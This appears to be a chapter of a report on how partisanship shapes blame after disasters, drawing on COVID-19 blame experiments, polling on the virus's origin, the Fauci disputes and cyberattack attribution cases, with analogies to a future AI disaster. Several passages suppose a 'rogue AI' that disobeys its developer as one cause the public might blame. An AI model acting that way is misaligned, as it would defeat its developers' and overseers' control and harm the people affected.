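In selective attribution, people who agree about what happened credit their own side for good outcomes and blame the other side for bad ones. During the recession of 2007–9, almost everyone in Britain recognized that the economy was getting worse, but supporters of the governing Labour Party blamed the government less than other people did.

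This happened quickly early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Graham and Singh (2023), in *Appendix to An Outbreak of Selective Attribution*, describe a survey of about 600 Americans every Sunday from March 8 to April 12, 2020. Democrats and Republicans made similar guesses about the number of cases and deaths. They grew more worried at about the same rate, and both increasingly avoided contact with other people. But Democrats' average blame for President Donald Trump rose by 4.4 points a week on a 100-point scale, while Republicans' rose by 1.6.

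Trump and other leaders were talking about the pandemic throughout those weeks, so cues from them might explain the difference. Graham and Singh therefore ran three experiments in which participants read short passages about topics such as case numbers, deaths and testing. Half read encouraging facts and half read discouraging ones. None of the passages mentioned the government or any politician. Participants then rated how well the country was handling the pandemic and how responsible the president was for that. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were, on a 100-point scale, among people who had read the encouraging facts.

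| Experiment | Participants | Country's performance: president's party | Country's performance: other party | President's responsibility: president's party | President's responsibility: other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020, under Trump | 1,059 | +16.3 | +17.3 | +6.0 | −7.0 |
| October 2020, under Trump | 2,504 | +17.5 | +16.5 | +9.9 | −5.9 |
| December 2021, under Biden | 4,484 | +13.8 | +12.8 | +2.7 | −4.0 |

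Supporters of both parties drew almost the same conclusion about the country but opposite conclusions about the president. The pattern reversed when Joe Biden, a Democrat, took office, so it isn't specific to Republicans or to Trump.

The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, since people don't like to blame their own party. Graham and Singh tested this against the possibility that people who think a president is competent may reasonably infer that someone else must have caused a bad result, just as they might doubt that a careful driver caused a crash. In that case, people would disagree because they were reasoning in the ordinary way from different starting beliefs.

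The second and third experiments measured both party identity and views of the president's competence. Participants reported, for example, whether they said "we" when talking about their party (identity) and whether they expected the government to perform better or worse under the president (competence). Under Trump, the effect of good news on how responsible participants held him was 22 points larger among people with the most favorable view of his competence than among those with the least favorable view, after allowing for party identity. Under Biden, the difference was 15 points. The effect of party identity, after allowing for views of competence, was only about a fifth as large and could have been due to chance.

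The third experiment tested this more directly by asking some participants to be evenhanded and telling them that they would have to justify their answers. A similar instruction had removed the influence of party endorsements in the energy study, but this one made no difference.

These results favor the competence explanation but don't rule out party loyalty. Graham and Singh could not randomly assign people's views of a president, and those views may have come from years of motivated reasoning. Either way, careful and sincere people could disagree about what caused an AI disaster. Supporters of a government that had approved the AI system might suspect a rogue model or a foreign saboteur, while its opponents might find official negligence more plausible.

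### Naming parties and jobs

If beliefs about officials matter this much, what people know about them should matter too. *Assigning Blame* (2006), a summary from START, a research consortium that studies terrorism, describes a test of this idea. In May 2006, the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo asked a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults to rank seven public officials by how much they deserved blame for the deaths and damage in New Orleans after Katrina. Some people saw the officials' parties, some saw their job titles, and some saw both.

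Party labels led people to blame officials of the opposite party. People made more principled judgments when they knew the officials' responsibilities. *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* (Malhotra, 2008) adds that job titles moved Democrats' and Republicans' judgments in the same direction, even though they disagree about the proper roles of state and national government. This suggests early news coverage of an AI disaster could reduce the partisan gap by explaining who was in charge of what.

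People still show partisan bias when they know who had the relevant job. In *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution*, Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2014) asked people about government appointees and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Presidents of both parties had nominated each official at different times, so the researchers could vary the party label on the same person. Partisan bias was strongest for officials whose jobs were relevant to the attacks. After an AI disaster, the head of an agency that oversees AI would probably face more of this bias than other officials.

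Partisans may be less divided over a foreign culprit than a domestic one. Peach, Ripberger and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing lies and laying blame*, surveyed 2,036 American adults in December 2021 about disinformation. Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed that disinformation was a serious risk. Democrats tended to blame right-wing groups and Republicans for it, while Republicans tended to blame left-wing groups and Democrats. They largely agreed on how responsible foreign governments were.

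People might still disagree about a foreign attack, because the survey asked about foreign governments in general. Peach and colleagues warn that the agreement could disappear if people were asked about a particular leader, such as Vladimir Putin. The pandemic survey partly supports this warning. On March 8, Republicans blamed China more than Democrats did, by 11 points, and the gap grew by almost 2 points a week. There was no such gap in how much they blamed bad luck or nature. An AI accident that looked like pure bad luck might therefore cause little partisan argument, but people would probably argue more if they thought regulators could have prevented it.

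### Expressive responding

All of this assumes that people believe what they tell pollsters. In a 2013 poll, some Louisiana Republicans said that Barack Obama was more to blame than George W. Bush for the poor federal response to Katrina, although Obama was a senator from Illinois at the time. Another 44 percent weren't sure who deserved more blame. iMediaEthics' *Democratic Pollster Discovers Ignorant Republicans* objects that the pollster included Obama's name to trick people. Some respondents may have been confused about the date or assumed that the question made sense. Others may have known that Obama wasn't president yet and taken the chance to criticize him anyway, which would be expressive responding.

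Researchers can look for expressive responding by paying people for correct answers. If the partisan gap shrinks, some of the original answers were probably insincere. They can also pay a smaller amount for "don't know", which discourages guessing, or ask a question whose answer anyone can see, such as which of two photographs shows the larger crowd. However, paid respondents may give the answer they expect the researcher to accept, even if they don't believe it.

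Paying people for correct answers is especially difficult when the cause of a disaster is still in dispute, because nobody knows which answer to reward. Researchers could let people bet on what an inquiry will conclude, but someone who distrusts the inquiry might sincerely believe one thing and bet on another. Watching what people do may be more informative. If people who blame a rogue AI keep using the same system for their banking, they may not hold the belief very firmly, although they may also have no convenient alternative.

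### When a dispute over a cause becomes partisan

A dispute over a cause is likely to become partisan under four conditions, each of which one can look for in a real case:

1. The known facts leave room for more than one account of who or what is to blame. Investigators may not know what happened, or they may have found several necessary causes.
2. At least one explanation reflects badly on a politician, agency or group that people associate with a party. The culprit may be foreign if the parties already disagree about that country.
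3. The parties' supporters trust different sources of evidence. Polls taken before an inquiry reports can show whether they trust the investigators equally.
4. Party leaders give competing explanations, and their supporters hear them. If the gap opens only afterwards, elite cues probably contributed.

The second condition is probably the most important. In the pandemic experiments, Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the president's responsibility even though the passages named no politician and both sides drew similar conclusions about the country's performance. Without a culprit whom people connect with a party, distrust and uncertainty can still produce a bitter argument, but Democrats and Republicans have less reason to take opposite sides.

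Whether a disaster meets these conditions can also change over time. A rogue AI might embarrass neither party at first, until someone points out that one of them had blocked a safety law or had received large donations from the developer's chief executive. An early poll showing agreement would be a poor guide to opinion a year later. A wide partisan gap over a disaster that met none of the four conditions would be evidence against this explanation.

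## COVID-19: an origin that the evidence did not settle

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 has met all four conditions. The disease began spreading in Wuhan, China, in late 2019 and has killed more than 1.2 million Americans, but scientists still can't say for certain how it started. The two main explanations are zoonotic spillover, in which the virus passed from animals to people, and a lab leak, in which it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Party leaders have taken sides, and some blame Anthony Fauci, who led the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and advised both Donald Trump and Joe Biden during the pandemic.

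### The evidence for spillover and for a lab leak

The case for spillover centers on the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Many of the first known patients had worked or shopped there or lived nearby. In 2023, scientists examined newly available genetic data from samples collected at the market, and PBS reported that their study linked the start of the pandemic to animals. Some virologists, including Angela Rasmussen, think this evidence is close to conclusive. In *Tulsi, Trump, and the War on Fauci* (2026), she writes that the evidence points to the market and is not consistent with a lab leak. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the Chinese authorities cleaned it out so quickly that they may have destroyed the best evidence.

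The case for a lab leak is more circumstantial. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses, is in the city where the pandemic began. In January 2021, the US State Department said the institute had experimented with a bat virus that was 96.2 percent similar to the pandemic virus, and that some of its workers had fallen ill with COVID-like symptoms in autumn 2019. But in a genome of about 30,000 letters, a 3.8 percent difference is more than 1,100 letters, too many for one virus to have come directly from the other. The institute might have had an undisclosed closer relative of the pandemic virus, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

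In 2021 the World Health Organization set up a panel of 27 experts to assess the competing explanations, which met 52 times and reported in June 2025. According to WHO (2025), the panel concluded that "the weight of available evidence" suggests spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal, but that it lacked much of the information it needed to evaluate every hypothesis fully. In a Nature article, excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 members later repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that nobody can be certain without more data. When the report came out, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that all hypotheses "must remain on the table", so people who favor a lab leak can quote the WHO as well as people who favor spillover.

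The organization asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and records of the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. China has not shared them. This secrecy is weak evidence that China is hiding a lab leak, because China has withheld the market records as well as the laboratory records. A government that wanted to avoid blame would have reason to hide either a leak or a badly regulated trade in wild animals. Many people still take the secrecy as a sign of a leak.

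### What American intelligence agencies concluded

American intelligence agencies had access to secret information but did not agree on how the pandemic began. According to Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?*, they agree that the virus probably emerged in Wuhan, that China did not create it as a weapon, and that both spillover from animals and a laboratory incident are plausible.

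By 2023, four U.S. intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, favored natural exposure to an infected animal, all with low confidence. The Energy Department favored a lab leak with low confidence, and the FBI did so with moderate confidence. The CIA and one other agency were undecided. In January 2025, the CIA also came to favor a laboratory origin, with low confidence.

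Low confidence means that the evidence behind a judgment is thin, fragmentary or questionable. It does not measure how likely the conclusion is, and an agency can lean toward a lab leak while regarding spillover as nearly as likely. Headlines that the CIA believes in a lab leak therefore make its view sound firmer than it is. Counting agencies also helps little, because they work from overlapping evidence. After the CIA changed its position, five bodies favored spillover and three favored a laboratory, but only the FBI had more than low confidence.

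### How American opinion changed

Pollsters have asked Americans about the origin of the virus since the first weeks of the pandemic, and their results look contradictory. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Democrats believe COVID-19 originated in Wuhan lab* reports a June 2021 survey by Politico and Harvard University in which 52 percent of Democrats favored a laboratory origin. Morning Consult's *As Debate Over COVID-19 Origins Heats Up Again* put the figure at only 32 percent in February 2023. About a week later, YouGov (2023) put it at 53 percent. The table compares the main polls that give results by party.

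| Poll | Answer counted | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, March 2020 | Developed intentionally, or made accidentally, in a lab | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| Politico and Harvard, June 2021 | Came from a laboratory in Wuhan | 59 | 52 | 7 |
| Morning Consult, February 2023 | Leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan | about 67 | 32 | about 35 |
| YouGov, March 2023 | "Definitely" or "probably" true that it originated from a lab in China | 85 | 53 | 32 |
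| Economist/YouGov, May 2025 | "Definitely" or "probably" true that it originated in a lab in China | 81 | 40 | 41 |

The results vary partly because the polls asked different questions. Pew asked how the virus came about and offered "naturally" as an alternative to a laboratory. Someone who thought researchers had collected a natural virus from bats and then let it escape might well have answered "naturally", so the poll probably undercounted belief in a leak.

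The two polls from early 2023 also differ in the answers they offered. Morning Consult asked respondents to choose between a leak, natural transmission, and having no opinion. Among Democrats, 32 percent chose a leak and 39 percent chose natural transmission, which leaves 29 percent with no opinion. If the Democrats with no opinion had split like the others, 45 percent would have chosen a leak. The same calculation raises the Republican figure from about 67 to about 83 percent. These adjusted figures are much closer to YouGov's 53 and 85 percent.

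YouGov asked respondents to judge a single statement rather than choose between explanations, so those who leaned only slightly toward it could call it "probably true". In Statista's breakdown of the March 2023 figures, 38 percent of Democrats said "probably" and 16 percent "definitely", compared with 32 and 54 percent of Republicans. Most of the Democratic majority that accepted the statement was therefore unsure.

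So "don't know" options and wording explain much of the difference in the level of belief, but not the partisan gap. Excluding undecided respondents from the Morning Consult poll widens that gap slightly, to about 38 points.

The Politico and Harvard poll is harder to reconcile with the others. A fifth of its respondents chose neither a laboratory nor an infected animal, so it did not force people to pick a side. With 1,009 respondents, sampling error could have shifted the partisan gap by several points, but hardly by 25. Robert Blendon, who designed the poll, had expected Democrats to reject the idea of a laboratory leak because Trump had promoted it. He suggested that they took it more seriously after President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to investigate in May 2021. If so, an elite cue narrowed the partisan gap. But Morning Consult found that overall belief in a leak barely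 changed between June 2021 and February 2023, so the near-agreement between the parties in the Harvard poll may have been brief or specific to that survey.

Polls by the same company with similar wording are a better guide to change over time. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who thought the virus came from a Chinese laboratory rose from 54 percent in May 2020 to 59 percent a year later and 66 percent in March 2023, then fell to 57 percent in May 2025. Nearly all the fall came from Democrats and independents. Belief dropped by 13 points among Democrats and by 4 points among Republicans, and the Republican drop could be due to chance.

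The CIA had moved toward the lab-leak theory in the meantime, so if Democrats had simply been following the agencies, their belief in it should have risen. But by May 2025, Trump was president again and the White House had endorsed the theory on its website. Some Democrats probably came to see it as a Republican claim. Others may have learned about the newer studies of the market. The polls cannot separate these explanations.

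### Accident, attack and cover-up

In March 2023, it was partly true that majorities in both parties had come to accept a lab leak, and that the parties disagreed only about whether China released the virus deliberately and whether officials covered it up. This common reading of the polls doesn't describe the later ones well.

YouGov's statement about a laboratory in China did not mention an accident. In the same poll, two thirds of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats thought the virus had definitely or probably been released on purpose, while one in five Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats thought it had not. Many people who accepted a laboratory origin therefore thought the release was closer to a foreign attack than an accident, although American intelligence agencies agree that the virus was not a weapon.

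If everyone who believed in a deliberate release also believed that the virus came from a laboratory, then 18 percent of Republicans and 18 percent of Democrats accepted a laboratory origin without accepting a deliberate release. The parties differed by 32 points on both questions. On this assumption, Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to believe in an accidental leak or to be unsure about the motive, and the whole difference between the parties came from people who believed the release was deliberate. The assumption may not hold for every respondent, but there is little evidence in these numbers of a shared belief in an accidental leak.

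Some Americans already suspected intent early in the pandemic. In Pew's poll of March 2020, 30 percent of Republicans and 16 percent of Democrats said someone had developed the virus intentionally, while 8 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats said a laboratory had made it accidentally.

Republicans and Democrats disagree less about whether there was a cover-up than is commonly thought. *63% Suspect COVID-19 Cover-Up* (Rasmussen Reports, 2026), a survey of likely voters in May 2026, found that 78 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats thought it at least somewhat likely that "some U.S. officials" had helped to conceal China's role. Most Democrats therefore suspected a cover-up, even though most of them probably no longer believed in a laboratory origin by then.

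An answer of "somewhat likely" is weak evidence of what people believe, though. In June, Rasmussen Reports (2026) asked whether the pandemic was part of a secret plan by global elites to reduce the world's population. Fifty-nine percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called this at least somewhat likely. Many people seem to agree when a poll question suggests a suspicion, almost regardless of what the suspicion is.

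Democrats and Republicans differ much more over whether to trust a named person than over whether to trust the government. In early 2025, an Axios poll found that nearly three quarters of Democrats trusted Fauci, but only about one in ten Republicans did. When YouGov asked in May 2025 about trust in what the government says on COVID-19's origin, without naming anyone, 55 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans had little or none. Most Republicans were distrustful even though Trump's administration had by then adopted the explanation that most of them favored.

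### How official statements became part of the dispute

In March 2020, five scientists published a paper about the virus, *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2*, in the journal Nature Medicine. They wrote, "we do not believe any type of laboratory scenario is plausible". According to The Nation, readers have opened the paper online more than five million times, and Fauci and Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), promoted it publicly.

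Some of the scientists in the early discussions had been much less certain in private. An article arguing against Fauci in Common Dreams, a left-leaning site, describes a tally of their views from early February 2020. Jeremy Farrar, then head of the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, sent it to Fauci and Collins. Edward Holmes, later one of the paper's five authors, put the odds at sixty to forty in favor of a laboratory origin. Michael Farzan, another virologist, put the chance of a laboratory accident at sixty or seventy percent, and Farrar himself was at fifty-fifty.

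Scientists may change their minds in six weeks for good reasons, but the public heard only the firm conclusion, so the earlier doubts looked as if they had been hidden when they came out. The Nation's *A House Subcommittee Releases Key Documents on the Pandemic Origin Paper* also reports that Kristian Andersen, a leading author, had told a journal editor that Fauci, Collins and Farrar "prompted" the work. In testimony to Congress, quoted on the University of Nebraska Medical Center site, Andersen denied that Fauci had prompted it in order to disprove a lab leak. Both statements could be true, since a senior official can ask for an analysis without asking for a particular result. CLG News' *Fauci accused of ghostwriting paper dismissing COVID lab leak theory* (2026), a repost of a Daily Mail story, reports that in November 2026 the NIH, now under Trump's appointee Jay Bhattacharya, asked Nature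 Medicine to investigate whether Fauci, Collins and Farrar had made undisclosed contributions to the paper.

The first international mission to Wuhan made the dispute over the virus's origin worse. In March 2021, its Chinese and foreign experts called a lab leak "extremely unlikely", though China had limited their access. The World Health Organization has since put the hypothesis back under consideration, so people who distrusted the first verdict can feel vindicated, even though the organization's later panel also leaned toward spillover from animals.

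In April 2025, after Trump returned to office, the White House launched a page that presented a Chinese laboratory as "the true origins of COVID-19" and accused the Biden administration of demonizing people who said the virus came from a lab. Chinese officials responded that the virus might have come from the United States.

On June 18, 2026, her last day as director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard released 67 documents with a press release from her office (ODNI) titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. In it, she accused Fauci of manipulating intelligence assessments and lying to Congress. Another statement, in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), calls the leak "unintentional". Gabbard's account contradicts the two thirds of Republicans who had told YouGov that the virus was released deliberately. She still traces the pandemic to a foreign laboratory but places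 much of the blame on Fauci, an American.

Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda at Georgetown University, compared the accusations with the documents in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* (2026). She accepts that American money reached coronavirus research involving the Wuhan institute through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, but she found nothing in the documents to show that this research produced the pandemic virus. The NIH denies that the viruses studied in the research it funded could have evolved into the pandemic virus.

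DiResta addresses the claim that Fauci steered the intelligence agencies by pointing to records of a June 2021 briefing at which he recommended scientists whom analysts might consult. In an email the next month, one official questioned whether analysts should follow such recommendations from a policymaker. Officials also considered Fauci as an outside reviewer of their assessment but rejected him because people would see him as having a conflict of interest. DiResta also addresses the charge that Fauci lied. She notes that Gabbard quoted Fauci's denial that he had discussed COVID-19 with intelligence agencies but left out his next remarks, in which he explained that they had briefed him about possible laboratory activity.

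DiResta calls both explanations plausible and does not think spillover has been proved. So she disagrees with Gabbard about what the documents show, and with Rasmussen, another critic of Gabbard, about how far the science has settled the question.

Fauci's accusers interpret some of the same conduct differently. In *Featured Files* (2026), Sen. Rand Paul's office faults Fauci for directing intelligence analysts to "conflicted authors" of the Proximal Origin paper, and says that he repeatedly asked colleagues to delete emails. Paul, a Republican, chairs the Senate's Homeland Security committee. Both sides accept that Fauci recommended scientists, but they disagree about whether this was ordinary advice from the government's leading infectious disease expert or an attempt to protect himself, and that depends on what one already thinks of him. Asking colleagues to delete emails would be more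 serious, but it would not be evidence that the virus leaked from a laboratory.

Few people will read all 391 pages. Many will rely on news reports, which differed even among conservative newspapers. The Washington Times (2026) attributed the accusations to Gabbard, while the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* said the documents "reveal" Fauci's steering.

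### Where the prosecutions stand

The only person close to Fauci who has been convicted is David Morens, his former senior adviser. Morens pleaded guilty on August 18, 2026 to conspiring to defraud the government, according to ABC News' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026). Prosecutors said he had used private email to keep discussions of coronavirus grants out of public records. He faced up to five years in prison, with sentencing set for November 12. The case was about concealing records, not the origin of the virus, and prosecutors did not charge Fauci in it.

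Biden had pardoned Fauci in January 2025 for any federal offenses connected with his government work since 2014. On July 29, 2026, Fauci appeared before Paul's committee and refused more than 100 times to answer, citing his constitutional right against self-incrimination. Associated Press' *Senate committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt* (2026) reports that the committee voted along party lines a week later to hold him in contempt. The pardon would not block a prosecution for contempt of Congress, because the alleged offense came after it.

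The committee referred the matter to the Justice Department without a vote of the full Senate. Brandenburg (2026), in *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department*, argues that federal law requires one. Brandenburg is a former Justice Department official, but he also runs the Georgetown institute where Fauci is a scholar. Some of Trump's own officials appear to have had doubts too, since Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report from August 27 that they were holding up the case. In late September, Brandenburg still described the decision as open. He also cited a New York Times report that investigators were searching the records of at least eight scientists for evidence of a lab leak.

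Fauci's silence reduced public trust in him even without charges. In a survey taken after the hearing, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that Americans' confidence in him as a source of health information had fallen between April and August 2026. Innocent people have good reasons to refuse to testify when a senator has said they belong in jail, but some viewers evidently took his refusal as a sign of guilt.

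### What people demanded

The demand with the broadest support was for an investigation. In the summer of 2021, almost two thirds of both Democrats and Republicans told Politico and Harvard that investigating the origin was extremely or very important. In a 2023 Morning Consult poll, nearly three quarters of Americans supported an American investigation. But in a YouGov poll the following week, only 35 percent were at least somewhat confident that a congressional investigation would identify the origin accurately.

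Belief in a lab leak led politicians to demand limits on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more transmissible or more harmful to study it. Trump issued an executive order to end federal funding for dangerous research of this kind. In a January 2026 letter, Rep. Paul Gosar's office (2026) challenged the NIH over millions of dollars for research on live bats, including a new facility in Colorado. Politicization therefore did not prevent all restrictions, but a later president can revoke an executive order.

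It is unclear whether the public was asking for a ban on gain-of-function research. *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory*, by the advocacy group America's New Majority Project, argues that widespread belief in a laboratory origin makes people more likely to support such a ban and a tougher line on China. But it bases this on the YouGov poll about the virus's origin, which does not show what people want done. In the Rasmussen Reports survey of May 2026, 55 percent of voters were not familiar with gain-of-function research, so most were unlikely to be pressing for a ban on it. Only 15 percent were very familiar with it. Half of Republicans said they knew of it, compared with 30 percent of Democrats, perhaps because Republican politicians talk about it more.

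A spillover origin would be a reason to control the wildlife trade. China banned the trade and consumption of wild land animals as food in February 2020, while the outbreak was still concentrated there. In the United States, market controls never became a popular demand the way prosecuting Fauci did. This may be because the markets were abroad and no American politician had anything to gain from the issue. So the explanation that most scientists on the international panel favored had the weakest political support in America, even though people could have acted on it without proving that a laboratory was innocent.

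### How far the comparison with AI holds

COVID-19 began abroad, but Americans still quarreled among themselves about its origin. Those who blamed a laboratory in Wuhan could connect it to Fauci through a research grant. After an attack involving a foreign AI model, politicians could look for a similar connection, such as an official who had approved the sale of computer chips to the model's developer. That official could be blamed even if the disaster would have happened without the sale.

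The polls also suggest that a broad label can hide a dispute over intent. People who suspected a careless technician and people who suspected the Chinese government both said that the virus came from a laboratory. Similarly, people who blame a rogue AI, a criminal or a foreign state could all say that AI caused a disaster. To find out whether the public agreed, a pollster would have to ask about each of these explanations separately and let people say they don't know.

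An AI disaster has no counterpart to a virus spilling over from nature, because every AI system has a developer. Even if everyone accepted that nobody intended the harm, they could still argue about the developer's negligence and about the officials who failed to prevent it. The argument over COVID-19 also has no counterpart to the rogue AI explanation, in which the system disobeys its developer.

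The greatest difference between COVID-19 and an AI disaster is in who holds the evidence. China holds the laboratory records, the early genetic sequences and the information about the animals, and the World Health Organization can only ask for them. The animals themselves are gone. After an AI disaster, much of the evidence would probably be in a company's computer records. If the company were American, a court could order it to hand them over, and several teams of investigators could examine exact copies.

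This advantage would disappear if the company had not kept its records or was in an uncooperative country, or if the attacker had run the AI on their own computers. Investigators would then be in much the same position as the panel that waited years for data from Wuhan. Even a company that handed over its records would have to convince people that nothing was missing.

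## Cyberattacks: how culprits are named and who believes it

After a cyberattack, investigators usually have records from the scene, which the experts on COVID-19's origin lacked. These records can show which machines the attackers used and what they did, but rarely whom they worked for, which is what the public most wants to know. A government that names a culprit also tends to keep its best evidence secret, so people have to decide whether to take its word.

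*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the work of identifying an attacker into three levels. Technical investigators ask how the attackers got in, analysts then ask what kind of operation it was, and political leaders and their senior advisers ask who was responsible and why. The answers tend to become less certain at each level because they depend less on computer records and more on judgment. The work doesn't always follow this order, since a spy agency may hear about an attack before the victim notices it.

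### From the first trace to a public accusation

Investigators usually start with a trace of the intrusion, such as an unfamiliar program or a connection to a suspicious server. They can compare the program with known malicious software. Researchers who examined a spying program called Duqu found that it shared important parts with Stuxnet, the program that had damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Few people had access to that code, so the researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both programs.

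Other traces give clues about the attackers themselves. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. According to the indictment, their network went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Researchers who examined a spying program called Careto found Spanish slang in it. But Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers can easily fake working hours, and language almost as easily. The most convincing published evidence tends to come from attackers' mistakes, such as using an old username that leads to a real name. Careful attackers make fewer mistakes, and victims with poor records may miss the ones that remain.

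Analysts next look for habits. Attackers often reuse servers and methods, so analysts can group several break-ins into one campaign and compare it with the work of known groups. They also ask what the attack required. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the Iranian plant and probably a set of the same centrifuges to test it on, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments. This step can fail because security companies draw the boundaries between groups differently. Attackers can also work from a stranger's hijacked computer, which may make its owner look guilty.

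Secret intelligence can fill some of the gaps. In 1998, American officials discovered that someone was stealing files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, in a case they called Moonlight Maze. Investigators combined the computer evidence with intercepted communications and reports from human sources. They also checked old aerial images of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. They concluded with reasonable certainty that the Russian government was responsible. Few private companies could do this, and governments that can do it are often unable to publish the results without exposing their sources.

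Secret intelligence doesn't remove the risk of bias. In 2012, an attack disabled 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Rid and Buchanan suggest that if Saudi investigators had traced it to local Shia activists, they might have been tempted to assume that Iran had given the orders, even without good evidence of a link.

That example concerns the hardest step, establishing who was behind the people who carried out the attack. Sometimes the evidence is good. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the online name "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping, then used photographs from his online albums to locate his office at a Chinese military headquarters in Shanghai. In other cases investigators identify only an individual. Many people blamed Russia for the attacks that overwhelmed Estonian websites in 2007, but Russia denied involvement, and the person Estonia fined was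 an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity. He could have acted on his own or with encouragement from Moscow.

Even complete records might not settle such a case, because people can disagree about how much encouragement makes a government responsible. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, notes that naming the party ultimately responsible raises legal, policy and political questions as well as factual ones. The invented power failure raised the same difficulty.

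Finally, someone has to decide whether to go public and how much to reveal. In an October 2012 speech, US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta described the attack on the Saudi oil company and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later. Newspapers widely reported this as an accusation, though he had given no evidence of a link. The 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers was far more specific about the victims and the stolen files, and Rid and Buchanan think this made the government more credible. They recommend publishing more detail and stating how uncertain each conclusion is.

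Governments have followed this advice only in part. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that only some official accusations mention evidence and few give a level of confidence. Disclosing more can alert the attackers, who also read these reports. When the security company Kaspersky published its findings on Careto, the operators dismantled their network within an hour.

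### A forged fingerprint at the Winter Olympics

In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the computer systems of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, shortly before the opening ceremony, shutting down display monitors among other things. North Korea was an obvious suspect, and the software seemed to confirm this. It contained a hidden record of the tools used to build it. SecurityWeek reported that the record matched known programs by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and nothing else in Kaspersky's database.

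But evidence from one of the victims in South Korea didn't fit, so Kaspersky's researchers looked again and found that the record didn't match the program it was attached to. They concluded on Securelist, the company's research site, that someone had deliberately copied it from a Lazarus program as a false flag, to make the attack look like someone else's work. Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky thought the attackers had chosen this clue because investigators would find it hard to prove that it was forged.

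How persuasive a perfect match is therefore depends on how hard it is to fake. Suppose, to use invented figures, that nine in ten of Lazarus's own programs carry the fingerprint. If only one in a thousand programs by other attackers carries a forged copy, finding the fingerprint multiplies the odds that Lazarus was responsible by 900. If one in ten does, it multiplies them by only 9. So investigators have to ask who else could have planted a clue before they can judge it.

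According to Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*, Kamluk said that attribution was "getting impossible". That seems too pessimistic, since his own team exposed the forgery within about a month. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary for lawyers, records that the British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020. The United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers on the same day. Russia had a motive, because the Olympic authorities had barred its team from competing under the national flag over doping, but it denied the accusation.

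The British statement came more than two and a half years after the attack, and that delay may matter more than the forgery. Anyone who stopped following the story in its first few weeks might still think North Korea did it. If the attack had killed people, governments would have been under pressure to respond much sooner.

### Why people disputed the Sony, DNC and SolarWinds findings

In November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published the company's private emails. They later demanded that Sony cancel *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. On December 19, the FBI blamed North Korea. It cited the malware's similarities to earlier North Korean software and connections to internet addresses that North Korea had used before, but said it could not reveal everything it knew. North Korea denied responsibility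 and proposed a joint investigation.

Some American security experts were also unconvinced. Two days before the FBI's announcement, Wired had published an article calling the evidence against North Korea flimsy. Other doubters suspected a disgruntled former employee. The FBI's director, James Comey, replied in January that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their real internet addresses, which only North Koreans used. The government gave a much fuller account in 2018, when it charged a North Korean programmer in a complaint of more than 170 pages.

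This dispute arose mainly because the stronger evidence was secret and the doubters could see only the weaker evidence. They were right that attackers can copy code and borrow servers. Neither Democrats nor Republicans had much reason to defend North Korea or to prefer the theory about a former employee, so the disagreement among experts did not become partisan.

In June 2016, CrowdStrike, a security firm hired by the Democratic Party's national organization, the Democratic National Committee (DNC), said that two groups linked to Russian intelligence had broken into the committee's network. Someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 then claimed to have done it alone. In July, WikiLeaks published nearly 20,000 of the committee's emails, which embarrassed the party just before it nominated Hillary Clinton for president. American intelligence officials publicly blamed Russia in October.

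Her opponent, Donald Trump, said in a debate that the culprit could be Russia, China or "somebody sitting on their bed that weighs 400 pounds." Officials concluded that a foreign government had interfered in the election and, after Trump won, that it had tried to help him. This gave Trump a strong reason to doubt the official account and Democrats a strong reason to believe it.

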